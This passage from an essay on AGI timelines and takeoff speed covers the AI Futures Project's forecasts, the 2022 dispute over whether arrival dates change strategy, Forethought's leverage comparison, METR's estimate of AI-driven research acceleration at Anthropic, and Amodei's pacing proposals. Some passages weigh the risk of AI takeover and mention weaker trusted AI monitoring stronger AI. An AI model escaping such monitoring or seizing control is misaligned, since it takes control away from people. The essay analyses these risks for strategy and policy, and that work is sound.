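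One reader of the reconstruction objected that companies cannot simply choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies have some influence, but mainly over how soon AGI arrives. If they bring AGI forward and takeoff is fast anyway, they lose preparation time without getting a slower takeoff.

Another reader imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, the technology allows a fast takeoff and alignment is hard, so acceleration cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, overhangs matter and alignment is only "tricky", so acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. Averaged over the two worlds, acceleration raises the chance from 3% to 25%. The 50% is a guess, and nearly all of the gain comes from it, so the example mainly shows how much the case for acceleration depends on believing that companies can control takeoff.

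Altman's preference also makes sense only if late AGI with a slow takeoff is unachievable. That combination would be even safer, and it may be possible. A limit on training alone lets chips accumulate, but a limit that also covered chip production would leave a much smaller overhang. Chips come from a fragile supply chain spread over several countries, and a few participants could slow production for everyone.

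### How the forecasts have aged

According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2040 with his own settings, but newer data moves that to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected. He had deliberately assumed that algorithms for AGI would take 2.5 years to double in efficiency, although most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years. He noted at the time that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years and speed up takeoff.

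The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, went from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year, as Lifland explained in the podcast interview AXRP's *50* (2026). In the group's December 2025 model, takeoff starts at the "automated coder", AI that can replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. Takeoff ends at superintelligence, which the group defines as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional. This period overlaps with Davidson's but differs from it.

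In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that this takeoff would last less than a year and a 60% chance of less than three years. The model's figures were 26% and 43%. Lifland raised them mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

Takeoff speed in this model depends heavily on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI has automated all AI research, better taste produces better AI, which has better taste, but new ideas become harder to find. If each doubling of research speed takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, as in the model behind *AI 2027*, and the first takes six months, then all the later ones finish within 20 months of the start. In the December model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only taste is improving, so the tenth would take about 31 months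 if the first took six. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. More chips and better coding also help, so takeoff can still be quick even if improvements in taste alone don't make the doublings faster.

Earlier AGI usually goes with a faster takeoff in this model too. Kokotajlo was unsure of this. He partly thought takeoff would be extremely fast if AGI came late, because vast amounts of computing power would have piled up by then. This is Altman's overhang argument, and the group had not settled it.

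Over the following months the group's dates moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August his median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). All three forecasts assumed that developers would go as fast as the technology allowed.

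The August revision also made takeoff somewhat slower in the model. The earlier version let developers benefit from better algorithms immediately, whereas in reality they have to train a new model first. The AI Futures Project found that including this step made very fast takeoffs less likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland still adjusted the model's results towards a faster takeoff. Halstead ruled out takeoffs shorter than six months in a quarter of the simulations and capped their length in others.

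The group revised its forecasts again on 10 November 2026, after an outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect AI that can replace all human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Kokotajlo had the group's earliest dates in August, and even his version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration this large by November. Davidson's newer, much simpler model reaches superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can keep progress accelerating.

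Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the new dates were a little too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz put the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warned that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move such dates a long way.

The November forecast leaves very little time before takeoff that could be traded for a longer takeoff. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. This would mostly add time when AI systems already do much of the work of AI research. According to the overhang argument, some of that time would be lost once the pause ended if chips had kept accumulating during it.

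## How much the arrival date changes decisions, from the 2022 dispute to 2026

In November, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace human AI researchers was about a year away. People were already arguing in 2022 about whether such forecasts should change anyone's plans. Miles Brundage, then working on AI policy at OpenAI, thought research on timelines was probably overrated, because the most useful actions were nearly the same whether AGI came fairly soon or fairly late.

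### The 2022 dispute

Brundage thought timeline research had already achieved much of its purpose. Surveys and statements from leading researchers had shown that AGI this century was a serious possibility, and slightly better evidence was unlikely to persuade those who still disagreed. He wanted better risk assessment, more coordination among developers, regulation, basic safety research, and competent people in companies and governments, none of which depended much on the date. He granted that someone who expected AGI in one year should act differently from someone who expected it in a hundred, but he rarely saw a smaller difference in timelines change the right decision.

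He also gave an example from his own work. He and his colleagues had been confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images between 2020 and 2022. They were right, but it did not help them prepare very much, because people still had to examine each system once it existed, find its particular risks and coordinate with other organisations.

John Wentworth (2022), in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, argued that whether AGI comes in 10, 30 or 100 years changes few decisions in alignment research, though it may matter a great deal for humanity's chances. He estimated that a team would need at most 18 months to build, test and deploy the best alignment idea available at any given time. If takeoff is further away than that, he argued, researchers should look for better ideas and understanding. He put the threshold for recruitment and training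 at about five years, because a talented beginner may need three to five years of study.

The thresholds depend on how long the work takes. A reader asked Wentworth whether he would care about timelines if deployment took five years, and he agreed that he would, on a scale of about five years. Longer work raises the threshold, which is why Byrnes's ten-year example gives a different answer. The same reader thought some theoretical work, such as defining what an agent is, pays off only after many years. Wentworth replied that useful theory mostly solves problems that many approaches share, so it should bring benefits along the way. If he is wrong, even the difference between 10 and 30 years could change what a researcher should study.

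Another reader pointed out that the arrival date is evidence about what kind of AI will arrive. If AGI comes within ten years, it will probably resemble current models, so work on understanding those models is more likely to carry over. Wentworth agreed that the kind of AI matters but thought people should investigate it directly. He gave the same answer about takeoff speed, which he thought was correlated with the date mainly because both depend on how the first AGI works.

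Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about AI risk, gave Brundage the example of projects that could absorb nearly all the funds available to people worried about AI, such as paying to keep a preferred AI company at the frontier. Suppose a project would be worth $1 billion if AGI came within ten years and nothing otherwise. A 10% chance of that justifies spending $100 million, and a 20% chance justifies $200 million. If the project costs $150 million, whether to fund it depends on the forecast. Shulman added that timelines also reduce the value of slow projects in other fields. A technology that takes 30 years to have an effect loses more than half its value if the median date for AGI is 20 years away, assuming that AGI makes it irrelevant. Brundage accepted the funding case as a prominent counterexample, though he thought it was less sensitive to the date than it looked.

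Siméon Campos, who works on AI governance, disagreed with Brundage more broadly. He thought a difference of more than a couple of years in when AGI arrives could change what people in governance should do, and compared arrival before 2030 with arrival after it.

| | AGI before 2030 | AGI after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely builders** | One of fewer than 15 companies already trying | More companies, perhaps governments, and a larger chance that China leads |
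| **Whom to influence** | Staff and managers at those companies | National governments, and researchers in China |
| **Whom to recruit** | Senior researchers and very motivated young people | Students, through general community building |
| **New organisations** | Accept founders who are good but not ideal | Wait a few years for better founders |

Campos was 75–90% confident in most of these contrasts, but only 65% confident that working with national governments was more promising for later AGI. One reader objected that the European Union was already preparing rules for general-purpose AI. Another thought it was a mistake to sort people by "their" timeline, since moving a median by two years changes the chance of AGI by any particular date by only a few percentage points. A planner who gives substantial probability to both earlier and later AGI needs some of the approaches from each column.

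### Greenblatt's three-year threshold

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt took a position between these two. He thought that a median forecast of 15 years rather than six made little difference to what people should do, but that strategy should change substantially if the chance of fully automated AI research within three years rose from 20% to 50%. He suggested that people mostly leave disagreements about dates unresolved until there is a large chance of very early arrival, for example more than 25% within two years, and then argue hard that arrival could be that soon.

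Greenblatt considered takeoff speed much more important than timelines for making the case that AI is dangerous. Takeoff speed also limits when his rule works. If one large algorithmic advance could set off a fast takeoff, people might not become 25% confident of AGI within two years until it is practically too late. Anyone who expects this should argue for preparation without waiting for forecasts to change.

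By late 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts were well past Greenblatt's example. For anyone who accepts those forecasts, the arrival date now matters even on Greenblatt's view, and on Wentworth's too.

One reply to Greenblatt came from an advocate of reprogenetics, here meaning the use of genetic technology to help parents have more intelligent children, who might eventually help solve alignment. Several funders had told the advocate that AGI was coming too soon for this to matter. If the work pays off only when AGI takes more than 20 years, a funder who sees a 90% chance of AGI within 20 years would give the project a 10% chance of being in time. A funder who sees a 40% chance would give it a 60% chance, making the project six times as valuable by that funder's estimate. For slow projects, differences between forecasts can therefore matter even when AGI is expected to be much more than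 three years away.

Timelines clearly change decisions, but some of those changes are mistakes. The leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt frontier AI development, complained that she had seen people treat the median forecast for AGI's arrival as a deadline, and so abandon projects that might do the most good in 2029 for faster but worse ones.

### Forethought's comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

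If AGI arrives later, people will have more time to act, but they may have less influence or be acting in a worse world. Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, published the research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* in January 2026. It compares the "leverage" of the same effort, meaning how much good it would do, if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The comparison leaves aside how likely each date is.

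For work on preventing an AI takeover, leverage is a product of two things:

leverage = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover

People often argue for focusing on scenarios where AGI arrives early because the risk is higher and fewer others will be helping. This argument considers only how much the work reduces risk. Forethought adds that the value of the future may also depend on when AGI arrives. Two of its researchers estimated this value by multiplying the chances of avoiding four kinds of failure.

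| Chance of | First researcher, 2027 | First researcher, 2035 | Second researcher, 2027 | Second researcher, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No extreme concentration of power** | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| **No other catastrophe** | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| **People with good enough values in power** | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| **No failure to reflect or to trade between values** | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
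| **Product** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

The researchers disagree about the value of the future by a factor of four or five, but only the ratio between each one's estimates for the two dates matters here. The first researcher's estimate is 1.29 times as high if AGI comes in 2035 as if it comes in 2027, and the second's is 1.54 times as high. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it in the 2027 case by about 1.3 points on the first estimate or 1.5 on the second.

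The comparison also depends on how likely each date is. If 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, the required reduction halves, to between about 0.65 and 0.77 points. A forecast that strongly favors one date can therefore easily outweigh the difference in value.

Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the last two rows of probabilities, which one researcher described as "illegible guesses". Both researchers also expected the future to be worth less in the 2045 case, mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would have more influence. Their reasoning is more useful than the ranking, since they said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first.

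Part of the date's effect in Forethought's analysis comes from takeoff speed. Like Davidson's model, the analysis links later AGI with a slower takeoff, but it adds another reason. AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs and more chip factories. Software is the quickest of these routes and probably the first that AI will automate, so an early takeoff would come mostly from better software. A slower takeoff would give more warning and leave institutions more time to use AI systems that people can still control. It would also help developers who rely on weaker, trusted AI to watch stronger AI, since this works less well when each new system is far ahead of the last. One of the researchers put the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% for 2027 and 10% for 2035, partly because of the expected slower takeoff. If takeoff in 2035 were just as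 fast, some of the later date's advantage would disappear.

Forethought thinks direct workers should concentrate on earlier AGI dates and funders on dates closer to 2035. An experienced researcher or policy-maker can start today and may well achieve more than 1.5 times as much risk reduction if AGI arrives in 2027 rather than later, because few such people will be working on the problem by then. Funders would find it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before 2027, because new organisations take time to set up and new researchers take time to train. With a later date and a slower takeoff, funders might also be able to hire human-level AI researchers in large numbers.

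Some work, such as preventing coups, would improve the future only if humanity keeps control of AI. Forethought thinks this is more likely the later AGI arrives, so it tentatively favours focusing such work on scenarios where AGI arrives in 2045.

### Planning for a broad range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that choosing between early and late AGI is a mistake for most people. Well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range, and many are very uncertain themselves. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between three and 100 years from now. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

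Ord thinks governments and academics should do much more to hedge against early arrival, when the world would be least prepared. But people already working on AI safety may be betting on it rather than just hedging. He gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. His forecast gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. Founding a research field or training students can also have benefits that compound over many years.

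The 80% depends heavily on Ord's forecast. If AI that can automate all white-collar work would make the book irrelevant, the book keeps at most 35–65% of its value under the AI Futures Project's November estimate, even before counting the years after 2027.

Ord points out another problem with planning around one early date. By 2035 different companies might lead AI, China might make its own advanced chips, and unemployment might have transformed public opinion. A policy that looks politically impossible today may be practical by then, and advocates who staked their reputation on 2027 may have lost their audience. One counterargument, based on option value, is that people who prepare for early AGI can usually turn to longer projects if it doesn't arrive, whereas people who plan for a later date can't go back and prepare if it arrives early. This argument is weaker for projects such as building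 a research field, which take years of sequential work that can't be rushed at the end.

### When people agree on the date

Ajeya Cotra, known for her work on AI timelines, argues in *Not all short timelines are created equal* (Planned Obsolescence) that even sceptics about AI risk now often expect AGI within five or ten years. She says they are less worried because they expect AGI to take much longer to transform the world.

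Cotra measures takeoff by progress in physical technology such as batteries, materials and robots. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace would then happen in each calendar year. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would improve itself far beyond human ability within months, then produce technologies that would have taken people centuries. Those who expect a slow takeoff think AI would also speed up its own development, but would first have to automate physical work such as making chips, so a radically different world would take years to arrive. Many sceptics expect AI to speed up research only modestly, or to be needed just to maintain the old pace.

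The importance of a lead in AI therefore depends on how fast technology is advancing. If each calendar year brings *m* years of progress at the old pace, a country's six-month lead equals *m*/2 years of progress at that pace. At 1.2 times the old pace, that is about seven months. At 400 times, it is 200 years, which could well be a decisive strategic advantage. Cotra thinks different expectations about this pace also explain much of the disagreement about whether AI could cause human extinction and whether people should slow it down.

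Some of the agreement about dates is also only apparent. Cotra suspects that people who expect AGI in a year or two often use the term for less capable AI, which makes the takeoff that follows look longer. Her comparison holds the date fixed to isolate takeoff speed, but she notes that people who expect a slower takeoff will probably also expect automated science to arrive later.

### METR's estimate and the proposals to slow takeoff

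In 2026 both the evidence and the policy debate shifted to the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. METR, which evaluates AI systems, produced the estimate that led the AI Futures Project to revise its dates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its Claude models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

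Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, looking at data on unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

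METR's central estimate puts Anthropic close to the start of the ever-faster doublings that Christiano guessed at in 2021, although faster progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over fully to other work. The evidence may also arrive late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

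On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress to give work on preventing risks time to keep up with AI's abilities (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

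At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a legal requirement that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next. He compares this to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to keep a nuclear reaction from running away. Anthropic will begin with a voluntary 14-day wait. Michael Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the company is also delaying the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks.

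The six-week delay happens once, so it mainly moves the date. A wait after every new model slows takeoff, and it matters more as the loop gets faster. Suppose, as in Christiano's guess, that the first doubling of research speed takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ten doublings then take about 12 months. If every doubling needs a new model, and research stops for two months before anyone can use that model, all ten take about 32 months. The first takes eight months instead of six, and the tenth takes about two months instead of less than half a day.

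A company could still continue its research during the wait by using its best older model, which may be only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the wait to the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, only two or three times the length of a single wait. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the delay stayed at 2.1 times the wait, gaining one year would require a wait of nearly six months after each model.

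Delaying the use of a model for research doesn't use up any preparation time beforehand, unlike Altman's proposal to bring AGI forward in the hope of a slower takeoff. Four months would be useful if researchers spent them testing a model close to the dangerous ones. But a delay does not by itself make anyone study the model's safety, so the benefit also depends on Amodei's other proposals, which include mandatory risk assessments and outside testing.

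Other critics think the approach is too weak. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he raised the slower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job.

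Amodei opposes a general pause because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay AI's benefits. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* why the AI Futures Project prefers a pause followed by an international agreement. The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China. It thinks pausing as soon as possible would gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the group would resume development only as fast as necessary to stay ahead, and would also try to slow China down.
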